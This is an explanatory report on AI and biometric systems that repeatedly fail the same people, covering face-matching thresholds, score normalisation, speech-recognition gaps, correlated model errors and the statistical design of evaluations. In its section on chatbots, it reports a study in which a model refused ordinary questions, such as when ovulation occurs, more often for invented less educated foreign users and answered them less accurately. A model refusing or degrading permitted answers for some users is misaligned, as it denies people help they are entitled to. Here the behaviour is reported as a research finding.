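An owner can even out false match rates between groups without retraining the system by setting a stricter threshold for groups whose members get high similarity scores when compared with each other. A border gate could do this, since a passport gives the traveller's sex and nationality. The gate would then reject more genuine travellers from those groups, and the border agency would be openly treating people differently by nationality, which may be unlawful.

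Group thresholds also protect people unevenly. In the earlier example of 1,000 young Ghanaian men, 26 all match one another and the other 974 almost never match anyone else. A stricter threshold for all 1,000 would improve the group's average, but the 974 would be rejected more often for the sake of protection that only the 26 need.

### Score normalisation

A threshold for each person avoids that problem. Score normalisation does the equivalent while keeping one threshold. Engineers in speaker recognition call the version described here Z-norm, and it has four steps:

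1. When Ben enrols, the system compares his template with samples from many strangers.
2. It stores the average and the standard deviation of those scores.
3. When somebody later claims to be Ben, the system subtracts Ben's stored average from the new score and divides by his standard deviation. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds what a typical stranger gets against Ben.
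4. It compares that number with a threshold that is the same for everybody.

Suppose the system used a plain threshold of 40 before, and that strangers' scores follow a bell curve:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' average score against the template | 20 | 22 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 6 |
| Chance that a stranger scores 40 or more | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 |
| Raw score that equals 4 standard deviations | 40 | 46 |

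Ben is a lamb. Strangers score only slightly higher against him than against Anna on average, but without normalisation they are more than 40 times as likely to get into his account. A normalised threshold of 4 makes the risk 1 in 32,000 for both. A stranger who scores 43 against Ben has a normalised score of (43 − 22)/6 = 3.5, so the system rejects him. The same score against Anna would normalise to 4.6, and the system would accept him.

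The higher threshold also makes the system reject Ben himself more often. If his own samples score 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, raising the threshold from 40 to 46 increases his failure rate from about 2% to about 16%. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a bank account, but it may not be for a worker who has to check in every day.

Normalisation can also help people the system rejects. The phantom and the chameleon in the earlier example both averaged 35 points higher against themselves than against others. With a standard deviation of 7, that is a gap of 5 standard deviations, so a single threshold of 4 would suit both. A worm who averages 45 against himself and 30 against others has a gap of only about 2, and normalisation can't help him because his scores against himself overlap with his scores against others.

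Whether the risk is equal depends on which strangers are used in step 1. If they are mostly Polish and Ben is Ghanaian, their scores will understate how closely another Ghanaian man would match Ben. A bell curve may also fit the extreme scores badly, which are the ones that cause false matches. The method would also still let in Ben's identical twin.

In verification, the system uses the average for the claimed identity. A search starts with a face and no name, but the system can still normalise each enrolled person's scores. This might have reduced the number of alerts from the Rite Aid image that set off 900. It could also protect innocent people in a police database, since anyone a retrospective search wrongly returns is enrolled. But it would make those same people harder for the police to identify if they did commit a crime.

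But the passer-by who keeps setting off false alerts is not enrolled, so the system has no stored average for her. It would have to recognise her before it could give her a threshold of her own. It could instead normalise her scores against the rest of the gallery, as some search algorithms do. But if she is a Black woman and the gallery is mostly white men, nearly all her scores will be low, and normalising will exaggerate her resemblance to the one Black woman on the list who looks a little like her. A system that adjusted by group would have to guess her ethnicity and sex from the image, and wrong guesses would add errors.

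### Better samples and a second biometric

If someone fails because of a bad enrolment photograph, retaking it can end the problem in one visit. Unlike a change of threshold, this has no downside for other users. It probably achieves the most for the effort of any remedy for false rejections, given how many hard fingerprint comparisons in the US-VISIT study came from people with good fingers. The system's owner does need to notice who keeps failing.

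Police can improve the photographs on their watchlists but often can't choose the probe image. Essex Police blamed their one false match on a poor watchlist image, according to PoliticsHome. Jones said in April 2026 that national guidance for searches covers image quality. The inspectors still found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Rejecting such images would lose the police some leads, as raising the threshold does.

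A second biometric helps different people depending on how the system combines it with the first. Suppose a face matcher always rejects ten people in a thousand, and the owner adds an iris matcher that rejects 1% of everyone's attempts at random. If passing either one is enough to get in, the ten fail only 1% of the time, but an identical twin can still get in through the face matcher. If the system requires both, the iris matcher stops the twin, but the ten remain locked out and everybody else fails 1% of the time. So the owner has to decide whether goats, whom the system keeps rejecting, matter more than lambs, who are easy to impersonate. Either way, everyone has to give the owner sensitive data about their irises as well as their faces.

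### Human review

The Home Office treats human review as the main protection against the bias in its software. Review can remove many false matches, but it doesn't make the rates equal across groups. If reviewers catch nine in ten false matches in each group, false positive rates of 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people become 0.4% and 0.004%, still a hundredfold difference. The ratio would grow if reviewers were worse at telling Asian faces apart, as people tend to be with ethnicities they see less often.

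Review can reduce errors only if someone carries it out. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Those officers had not received the training, although the Home Office says that the police reissued it after the test.

In Ottawa, police plan to have several trained analysts check each possible match independently, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition*. If one analyst wrongly accepts 30% of look-alikes, two who err independently would both accept only 9%. But analysts will tend to find the same pairs of photographs difficult, so the true figure would lie between 9% and 30%. An officer who asks where the suspect was that day adds information that the photographs cannot supply, so this kind of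 human review is the most likely to help someone who really does resemble an offender.

### A way in without the biometric

People whom no matcher can recognise need another way to prove who they are, such as a PIN, a card or a check by a member of staff. The system's owner can provide this without finding out why recognition fails. It doesn't change the matcher's error rates, so it doesn't improve a supplier's test results.

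To provide a fallback, the owner pays for staff and takes on a security risk, because an impostor can pretend that the scanner isn't working and use the fallback instead. Strict checks keep impostors out but put the burden back on the people who need the fallback. If it takes ten minutes longer than the scanner and a worker needs it for 250 checks a year, she loses about 42 hours annually. An employer could pay her for that time.

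A person wrongly flagged by a camera has no comparable route, because she never asked to use the system. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, spent 30 minutes proving his identity to police after a false match, according to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office has not assessed the case for a scheme to compensate people wrongly identified by live facial recognition, Jones said in February 2026, and it has set no limit on the share of identifications that may be wrong.

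After a false alert, police could check whether the watchlist photograph is poor and replace or delete it. They could also record that the passer-by is not the person pictured. But to apply that record at the next camera, they would have to keep her face template, and she may not want to be in a police database to avoid further false alerts.

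## Do other AI systems also fail the same people again and again?

An AI system that transcribes speech, answers questions or reads X-rays can have a low average error rate and still serve some people badly. Studies of such systems support three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some groups get worse results than others. The second is that a system can do badly on a kind of case nobody has labelled, so a comparison of known groups misses it. The third is that some individuals get a wrong result from every available system. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. In the earlier system C, for example, women failed nine times as often as men, but the system locked nobody out.

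### Speech recognition

Speech recognition turns speech into text, while the speaker recognition in the 1998 study identifies who is talking. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate (WER), the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found higher word error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on how such errors affect users, attributes the gap mainly to training on Standard American English from mostly white speakers. It also describes a study by Wassink and colleagues of four varieties of English from the Pacific Northwest. White speakers had the lowest error rate, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano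 English.

A gap like this can come from the words people use as well as from their voices. Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,470 recordings of US speakers, removes differences in wording because everyone reads the same sentences. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) uses it for this reason to compare several speech recognisers. But results on Fair-Speech do not show every expected gap. In the raw results in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), men had a much higher WER than women, and several groups of non-native speakers did significantly better than average. Some subgroups had too few speakers to support a conclusion.

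These results show that the choice of recordings can change which group a system appears to serve worst. They don't refute the 2020 study, because people reading a prepared sentence aren't using the grammar of their own dialect.

According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, studies of multilingual speech recognition have found that accuracy gaps for the worst-served groups can persist or even widen as the average word error rate falls. The survey also notes that most research compares groups rather than individual speakers.

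### Chatbots that answer some users worse

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether language models answer the same question less well for some users. They put a short user biography before each multiple-choice question and compared the results with a control without one. They used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions.

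In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country but kept the hobbies and other details the same. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
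| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian user, by four for the less educated American and by less than one for the more educated Iranian, so the combination of traits mattered far more than either trait alone. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 did much worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so prejudice against less educated users can't be the whole explanation. The extra text may have made a small model less accurate. On the misconception questions, though, Llama 3 scored 50.1% for the less educated Iranian and 44.1% with no biography.

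Some of Claude's failures were refusals. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control. It declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation occurs, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

Real users seldom introduce themselves this way, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other two in 2024, although MIT News' *Study*, an article on the work's presentation at the 40th AAAI conference, refers to "leading AI models".

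Later studies changed how the user writes, which is always available to a chatbot. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test that rewrote questions in other varieties of English. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 to 20 on another. But these figures cover only questions that a model had already answered correctly in standard English, so accuracy started at 100%. Some of those answers were presumably lucky, so accuracy could fall on a second attempt even if the dialect made no difference. The drop over all the questions was smaller.

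*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also reports lower accuracy for African American English, with average drops of 15.5% on social science questions and 18.2% on humanities questions. The drop was slight on a separate set of reasoning tasks.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used about 174,000 real user requests for writing help to produce 190,911 versions that varied in fluency. They gave these to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models didn't copy misspellings into their answers, but they did mirror the user's vocabulary and style of argument. Answer quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. This is better evidence of unequal service to ordinary users than the biographies are, although it doesn't cover the closed models that most people use.

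Disadvantaged groups do not always get the worse results. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested predictions about drug side effects and found that a specialised medical model was less accurate for users with postgraduate degrees or private insurance. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had 14 language models each judge 24,024 pairs of job applications. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or a preference for Black applicants of up to three percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, favoured men by 1.9 points, while the later models favoured women or showed no gap, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for its successor.

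### Failures in a group nobody labelled

Testers can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to which. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) showed that records often don't identify important groups. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and subsolid tumours, and tumours in the centre and at the edge of the lung. A model that often misses one type can still have a good overall score for lung cancer. The researchers call this hidden stratification and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

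Suppose a model learns to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Among 1,000 patients with the condition, it detects 95% of the 800 who already have a tube and 50% of the 200 who don't. Its overall detection rate is 86%. The 200 untreated patients need the diagnosis most, but if the hospital's test data record only age and sex, comparing results by age and sex may not reveal the problem.

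Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Doctors can label the subtypes in more detail, but someone has to suspect which subtypes matter. An auditor can search the model's errors for a pattern. An algorithm can also cluster similar images without any labels, and the tester can then check whether some clusters have more errors.

Clustering can miss images that fail for the same reason, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). It usually works on the network's internal representation of each image, but training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how the image was taken. If one of those differences causes errors anyway, the affected images may not form a cluster. Most methods that train a model to do well on its worst-served group require the groups to be known, so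 they don't avoid the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a way to find groups when the records are incomplete or missing.

A hidden group in medical imaging is a set of images, and a patient with one image in the group may not have another. A patient whose X-ray was badly exposed may get a good one next time, but a patient with a subsolid tumour will still have it at the next scan, so a model that misses such tumours may miss it again.

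### People whom every system fails

If a bank's telephone system can't understand a caller, she can try another bank, but she is much worse off if no bank's system understands her. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call it systemic failure when someone gets a bad result from every system they deal with. They are concerned that it will become more common as companies build their systems from the same data and models, or buy them from the same few suppliers.

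Some people will get a bad result from every system by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that would occur if the systems' errors were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 20% of 1,000 people independently, the expected rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, or eight people. If 80 people get a bad result from all three, the ratio is 10. Each system's error rate is 20% in both cases, so testing the systems separately can't reveal whether they fail the same people.

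In one experiment, models learned from US census survey records to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. Across the experiments on such records, the ratio was generally higher when the models learned from the same people's records than when each model learned from different people's records. In the census data it was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so a comparison by race would have missed most of the overlap.

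Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had higher ratios than models built on a shared pretrained model, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the same comparison to commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They covered three tasks, with three competing systems for each, and used 11 datasets. Four of the datasets give these results:

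| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Positive or negative text (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

The observed rate exceeded the expected rate on all 11 datasets. The ratio is about 5 for spoken digits and about 260 for spoken commands, but this doesn't make spoken commands the worse case for users. The expected rate is tiny when systems are accurate, which inflates the ratio. The proportion of the best system's errors that the other two share is a more useful measure. It is between 50% and 60% in these four datasets, so someone whom the best system misunderstands has only about an even chance of finding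 a competitor that does better.

Toups and colleagues counted recordings, images and pieces of text rather than people. All three systems may misread one photograph of someone and read her next one correctly. Similarly, most of the hard comparisons in the US-VISIT fingerprint study came from people whose fingers usually matched.

Amazon's system for judging whether text is positive or negative cut its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 cases that it and two competing systems had all got wrong, but it also made 78 new errors on cases that both competitors already got wrong, so the number of cases that every system failed did not change. On average across the systems studied, only about 10% of a system's improvement came on cases that both competitors had failed, although such cases were 27% of those it could have improved. These results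 suggest that a lower error rate mostly does not reflect gains for the people who had the most trouble, though buyers may assume that it does.

Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did, but the dermatologists' overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone. The rate at which both models were wrong was 8.2% above the expected rate for the darkest skin and 1.5% below it for the lightest, so a second opinion from the other model was least useful to patients with the darkest skin.

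### Shared flaws or hard cases?

Systems can fail the same people without sharing a flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example are hard cases, whom each system fails 50% of the time, and each system fails the other 750 people 10% of the time. Each system's overall error rate is still 20%, and the systems' errors are independent within each group. But all three systems now fail an expected 32 people (250 × 0.125 + 750 × 0.001), four times the original eight.

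Toups and colleagues calculated that this explanation would require about a quarter of the cases to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they thought quite extreme. They also had ten people's judgments of each face in one of the emotion datasets. Systems failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that were clear to nearly everyone.

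Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

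The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random to rank résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models weren't necessarily wrong about them. Kim and colleagues also found a benefit when all the firms used the same model. In a simulation where each applicant could take only one job, those who were hired were more likely to get a firm they preferred.

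Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object to this way of measuring agreement. When they added question difficulty to the calculation, much of the excess agreement on the same two leaderboards disappeared, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so he is criticizing his own earlier method.

But the correction can also remove real overlap. Jo and colleagues had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects look difficult, and the calculation treats the shared failure as normal. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation became visible when they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement,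 so data on right and wrong answers alone cannot settle whether models fail together for reasons other than difficulty.

For someone who needs a correct answer, how often every model is wrong matters more than how often two models agree, and pairwise agreement isn't enough to work it out. Suppose three systems are tested on the same 40 people, each fails 20 of them, and every two systems have ten failures in common. All three could be failing the same ten people, or there could be no one that all three fail.

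*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but choosing a different one of the 67 models would not have helped with those 17.

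The form of the question also matters. On graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, Chen found no question that every model missed. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, every model missed the same 12.7%. With 67 models choosing from several options, at least one will usually guess correctly.

AI systems that check each other's work can also make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. About half of the shared mistakes came from judges seeing a contradiction that wasn't there, which suggests that the overlap comes from a shared tendency to see contradictions as well as from hard items.

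### The same question asked again

Most benchmarks record whether a model answers a question correctly on one try, much as many biometric tests use one or two samples per person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency. Its 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for people and come in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

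The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 tries in a family to be right. Some drop is inevitable, since 16 tries give more chances to fail than one. But if every try had carried an independent 3% risk of error, the models would have got all 16 right in only about 60% of the families. They did much better because their errors were concentrated in relatively few questions.

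The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, behaves almost exactly like system B, the earlier example in which the same ten people always fail. In four tries at each question, it was right every time on 97.5% of questions and wrong every time on 2.1%, so a retry could change the result for only 0.4%. The weakest model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right every time on 52.6% and wrong every time on 16.4%, so asking again could help with nearly a third of the questions. Asking again is most useful with a poor model. A user who gets the same wrong answer twice from a good model may take the repetition as a sign that the answer is right.

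Different models also tended to fail the same question variant within a family. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed variant accounted for 61% of the errors on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed on a random variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Humans and models found different questions difficult. Models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures, while people did best on pictures. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three solved. These results are evidence against the idea that models fail together only on questions that are hard for everyone.

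The benchmark overstates how often ordinary users will see these failures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group got wrong. They also dropped questions that too many people failed, but a single person still answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' score on one try.

### Where the comparison with biometrics breaks down

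Most other AI tasks have no exact counterpart to a false match, which involves two people. When a speech recogniser misunderstands a man or a model misses his tumour, the mistake involves only him. The risk of such a mistake also doesn't grow with the number of other people enrolled, as the risk of a false match does in a police search. Evidence from other AI systems is therefore relevant to goats, but hardly at all to lambs and wolves.

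Chatbot users also choose their own questions. A traveller brings the same face to the gate every time, so their error rate is a fairly stable measure of how well the matcher works for them. A chatbot user's error rate depends heavily on what they ask. Someone who wants recipes may rarely see an error, while a shop assistant who asks the chatbot to count items in photographs of crowded shelves may see one every day, even if it would answer the same question equally well for both. Users also adapt to errors. If the shop assistant stops uploading photographs, the errors disappear from the company's records even though the model is no better at counting.

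In hiring, it may not be clear what counts as an error. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but employers can reasonably disagree about an applicant. Someone rejected 20 times may have been misjudged in the same way each time, or every rejection may have been reasonable.

The closest parallel is probably speech recognition, because people use the same voice on every call. A speaker whom one system repeatedly misunderstands is much like the goats described in 1998. Finding such speakers would require many recordings of each person and error counts for each speaker, which the comparisons of dialects and demographic groups do not provide.

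## How should an evaluation be designed to find the people a system fails?

To find the people a system repeatedly fails, a tester must test each person many times, in both biometrics and speech recognition. The tester recruits people and tries the system on each of them on different days and devices, then calculates each person's error rate, checks whether the errors are concentrated in a few people, compares groups and publishes a report. The main example here is a verification system with 1,000 test users, 20 attempts per user and an average false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%.

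### Recruiting people and repeating the trials

A small test may include nobody with a rare problem. Under the "Rule of 3" that Mansfield and Wayman describe, if N independent trials produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/N. By the same arithmetic, if one person in 500 has fingers that a scanner cannot read, a tester needs to recruit about 1,500 people for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 1,000 people the chance is about 86%.

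Volunteers may also differ from the system's real users. Mansfield and Wayman warn that people with unusual features, people with regular jobs and people with physical disabilities may be scarce among volunteers. They suggest that testers choose volunteers unevenly if necessary to include known problem cases, so a fingerprint tester might seek out manual workers. Testers should then weight the average to match the real users. If 100 manual workers fail 6% of the time and 900 other people fail 0.5%, the raw average is 1.05%. But if only 2% of real users are manual workers, the weighted average is 0.61%.

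With four attempts on each of five days, a tester can distinguish someone who had a bad day from someone who always has trouble. Twenty attempts in one afternoon would all share the same light, clothes and dry skin. If Maria fails all four attempts on Tuesday and none on the other days, while Tom fails once on each of four days, each has an error rate of 20%, but Maria may only have had a cut finger. Using at least two scanners also shows whether the trouble comes from one machine.

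An evaluation should also leave a gap between enrolment and testing, because people's features change over time. Mansfield and Wayman suggest two to three weeks for fingerprints, about as long as an injured finger takes to heal, and one or two months for faces.

Testing people on different days doesn't reveal a bad enrolment, because every attempt is compared with the same template. A tester who saves the images can enrol each person a second time and compare the same samples with the new template. If a person's failures disappear, that person needed a better enrolment rather than a better matcher.

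A tester may be most tempted to remove the people this kind of test looks for, treating them as bad data. Mansfield and Wayman advise excluding data only for reasons that the tester fixed in advance and that don't depend on the scores. They also warn that some suppliers' software records a sample only if it matches, so somebody has to write down the failures by hand. A person who can't enrol should be counted in the results as failing every time.

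### An error rate for each person

Twenty attempts give only a rough idea of one person's error rate. A person with a true rate of nearly 14% will still get through 20 attempts without a failure about 5% of the time. Showing that one person's rate is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure. A test of ordinary size therefore can't show that the system works well for any particular person.

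It can find people for whom the system works badly. Suppose the tester flags everyone with three or more failures:

| Person's true error rate | Chance of three or more failures in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | more than 99.9% |

Flagging people who fail at least three of 20 attempts catches nearly everyone who fails half the time, but misses two thirds of the people who fail one time in ten. Doubling the number of attempts would help, but with 1,000 people that means 20,000 more. Bringing back only the flagged people and testing each of them another 100 times, on new days, would take 2,500 more attempts for 25 people.

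The new attempts also avoid a problem with the 1998 figure, which seems to have used the same data to pick out the goats and to count their misses. Someone who fails three times in 20 will fail about 15 of the next 100 attempts if their true rate is 15%, but only about one if their true rate is 1% and the early failures were bad luck.

### Are the errors concentrated?

If everyone has the same 1% chance of failure on each attempt, about one person in 1,000 will have three or more failures in 20 attempts. Finding ten such people among 1,000 is strong evidence that failures are concentrated in certain people, since chance alone would produce ten or more only about once in ten million tests.

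Real tests are untidier, because some people miss a session and make fewer attempts. A shuffle test handles this:

1. Count the people with three or more failures.
2. Keep each person's number of attempts and the total number of failures, but deal the failures out at random among all the attempts.
3. Count the people with three or more failures again.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and see how often the shuffled count is at least as high as the real one.

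This test works directly on errors, unlike the tests in the 1998 study, which use scores. But it can't separate failures that cluster by person from failures that cluster by day, so Maria's four failures on one Tuesday would count as concentration.

A different shuffle tests whether failures are tied to particular people across days. For each day, the tester randomly reassigns the results among the people who came that day, keeping each person's four attempts together. This preserves bad days but breaks the link between a person's results on different days. If many more people failed on three or more days in the real data than in the shuffled data, the failures are tied to the person, or at least to the person's template.

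### How unequal are the risks?

A shuffle test shows that people differ, but not by how much. The beta-binomial model can estimate that. It assumes that each person has a fixed error rate of their own, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b). The probability that a randomly chosen person fails k of m attempts is

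P(k) = C(m, k) × B(k + a, m − k + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, which statistical software can calculate.

The model also gives the correlation between two attempts by the same person, r = 1/(a + b + 1). r is 0 if everyone runs the same risk, as in system A, and 1 if each person either always passes or always fails, as in system B. An average risk of 1% and an r of 0.3 correspond to a = 0.023 and b = 2.31.

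The same average and the same r can still hide different situations. In the last column of this table, three people fail every time and the other 997 fail 0.7% of the time, which also gives an average of 1% and an r of about 0.3:

| Failures in 20 attempts | Equal risk | Beta-binomial, r = 0.3 | Three people always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 818 | 944 | 866 |
| 1 | 165 | 21 | 122 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
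| 3 to 9 | 1 | 21 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 to 20 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Under the beta-binomial model, about 25 people have serious trouble, to varying degrees. In the last column only three do, and they need a way to get in that doesn't use the biometric. A tester who fits the model should therefore compare its predictions with the actual counts and publish those counts.

Published results sometimes allow an estimate of r. In the Corsight test, the National Physical Laboratory reported misses on 10.7% of walks at a threshold of 55, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the roughly 4,000 walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. The difference implies an r of about 0.26, so misses clustered by volunteer. But each volunteer made all ten walks on one day, some in sunhats or sunglasses, so the test can't show whether the same people would be hard to recognise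 on another day.

### How many trials is a test really worth?

Correlation between attempts by the same person also makes the average less certain. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation is r, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative about the average. With m = 20 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 20,000 trials give about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. The 95% interval for an FNMR of 1% is then roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. Treating all the trials as independent would give 0.9% to 1.1%.

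Extra attempts from the same people soon add little information. With 1,000 people and a correlation of r = 0.3 between attempts by the same person, even an unlimited number of attempts per person is equivalent to no more than about 3,300 independent trials. Mansfield and Wayman therefore recommend recruiting as many people as practicable before collecting more attempts from each.

Their example shows that repeated attempts can still be worthwhile. For the same effort, they say, a tester could have 200 volunteers make three attempts on each of two visits, or 240 volunteers make one attempt each. With r = 0.3, the 1,200 repeated attempts are equivalent to 480 independent ones, twice as many as the 240 single attempts. The repeats are better unless r is above 0.8.

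An evaluator who wanted only the average would spread 20,000 attempts over 5,000 people, which at r = 0.3 would be as informative as more than 10,000 independent trials. But four attempts per person would identify few of the people whom the system repeatedly fails. A reasonable compromise is to test many people briefly and then retest a few of them at length.

### Resampling people instead of attempts

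A tester can use the bootstrap to calculate an interval without choosing a value of r or a model. The bootstrap imitates running the test again with other people. The tester writes each person's attempts and failures on a card, then draws 1,000 cards at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The tester calculates the average for the drawn cards, then repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

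Each draw should consist of whole people rather than individual attempts. In system B, where ten people account for all 200 failures, drawing people gives an interval of about 0.4% to 1.7%, because a draw may include those ten people's cards only four times or as many as 17. Drawing attempts would give about 0.9% to 1.1%, which would be right for system A but much too narrow for system B, where a different thousand people might easily include five or 15 goats.

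### False matches involve two people

Every comparison of two different people shares a person with many others. In the earlier example of the woman whose template accepts everyone's samples, all 999 false matches have a single cause. Mansfield and Wayman give an approximate variance for the false match rate (FMR) that takes this into account. With n people, m samples from each and an observed FMR of q,

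V ≈ Σ (cᵢ + dᵢ)² / (m²n²(n − 1)²) − 4q²/n,

where cᵢ is the number of false matches against person i's template and dᵢ is the number that person i's own samples cause. In the woman's case, n is 1,000, m is 1 and q is 0.1%. The square root of V, which is the standard error, is also about 0.1%. Treating the 999,000 comparisons as independent would give about 0.003%, some 30 times too small.

Mansfield and Wayman also describe a bootstrap for false matches, but as written it would miss this problem. It draws people at random, then draws a separate set of templates for each person. The woman's template would appear in about the same number of sets in every resample, so the false match rate would hardly vary. Drawing one list of people and using it for both the samples and the templates is safer. She is then sometimes absent and sometimes listed two or three times, so the confidence interval is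 suitably wide.

The watchlist used in a test is also a sample. A passer-by may have false alerts only because of one photograph on it, and a test with a single list can't show how much the results depend on that list. The National Physical Laboratory had about 180,000 extra photographs of 116,000 people, enough for ten separate watchlists of 18,000. Testing each volunteer's walks against all ten would show who has false alerts with one list and who has them with several. False alerts with several lists would be much more worrying, because changing the list would not help those people. The tester should keep all the photographs of one person on the same list, as a police force might.

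### Groups and their intersections

The tester compares groups after examining the results for each person, because a few individuals can produce a group difference. The tester calculates a rate for each sex, age band and ethnicity, and then for combinations of these, such as Asian women over 65. The same resampling applies, because a person's attempts are correlated whatever group they belong to.

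Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, designed a test of this kind that non-specialists can follow:

1. Calculate the overall FNMR and the rate for every group.
2. Draw people at random with replacement, together with their attempts, failures and group labels.
3. Recalculate every group's rate, and record the largest change from the original rate in any group.
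4. Repeat this thousands of times. A high percentile of the recorded changes becomes the margin of error.
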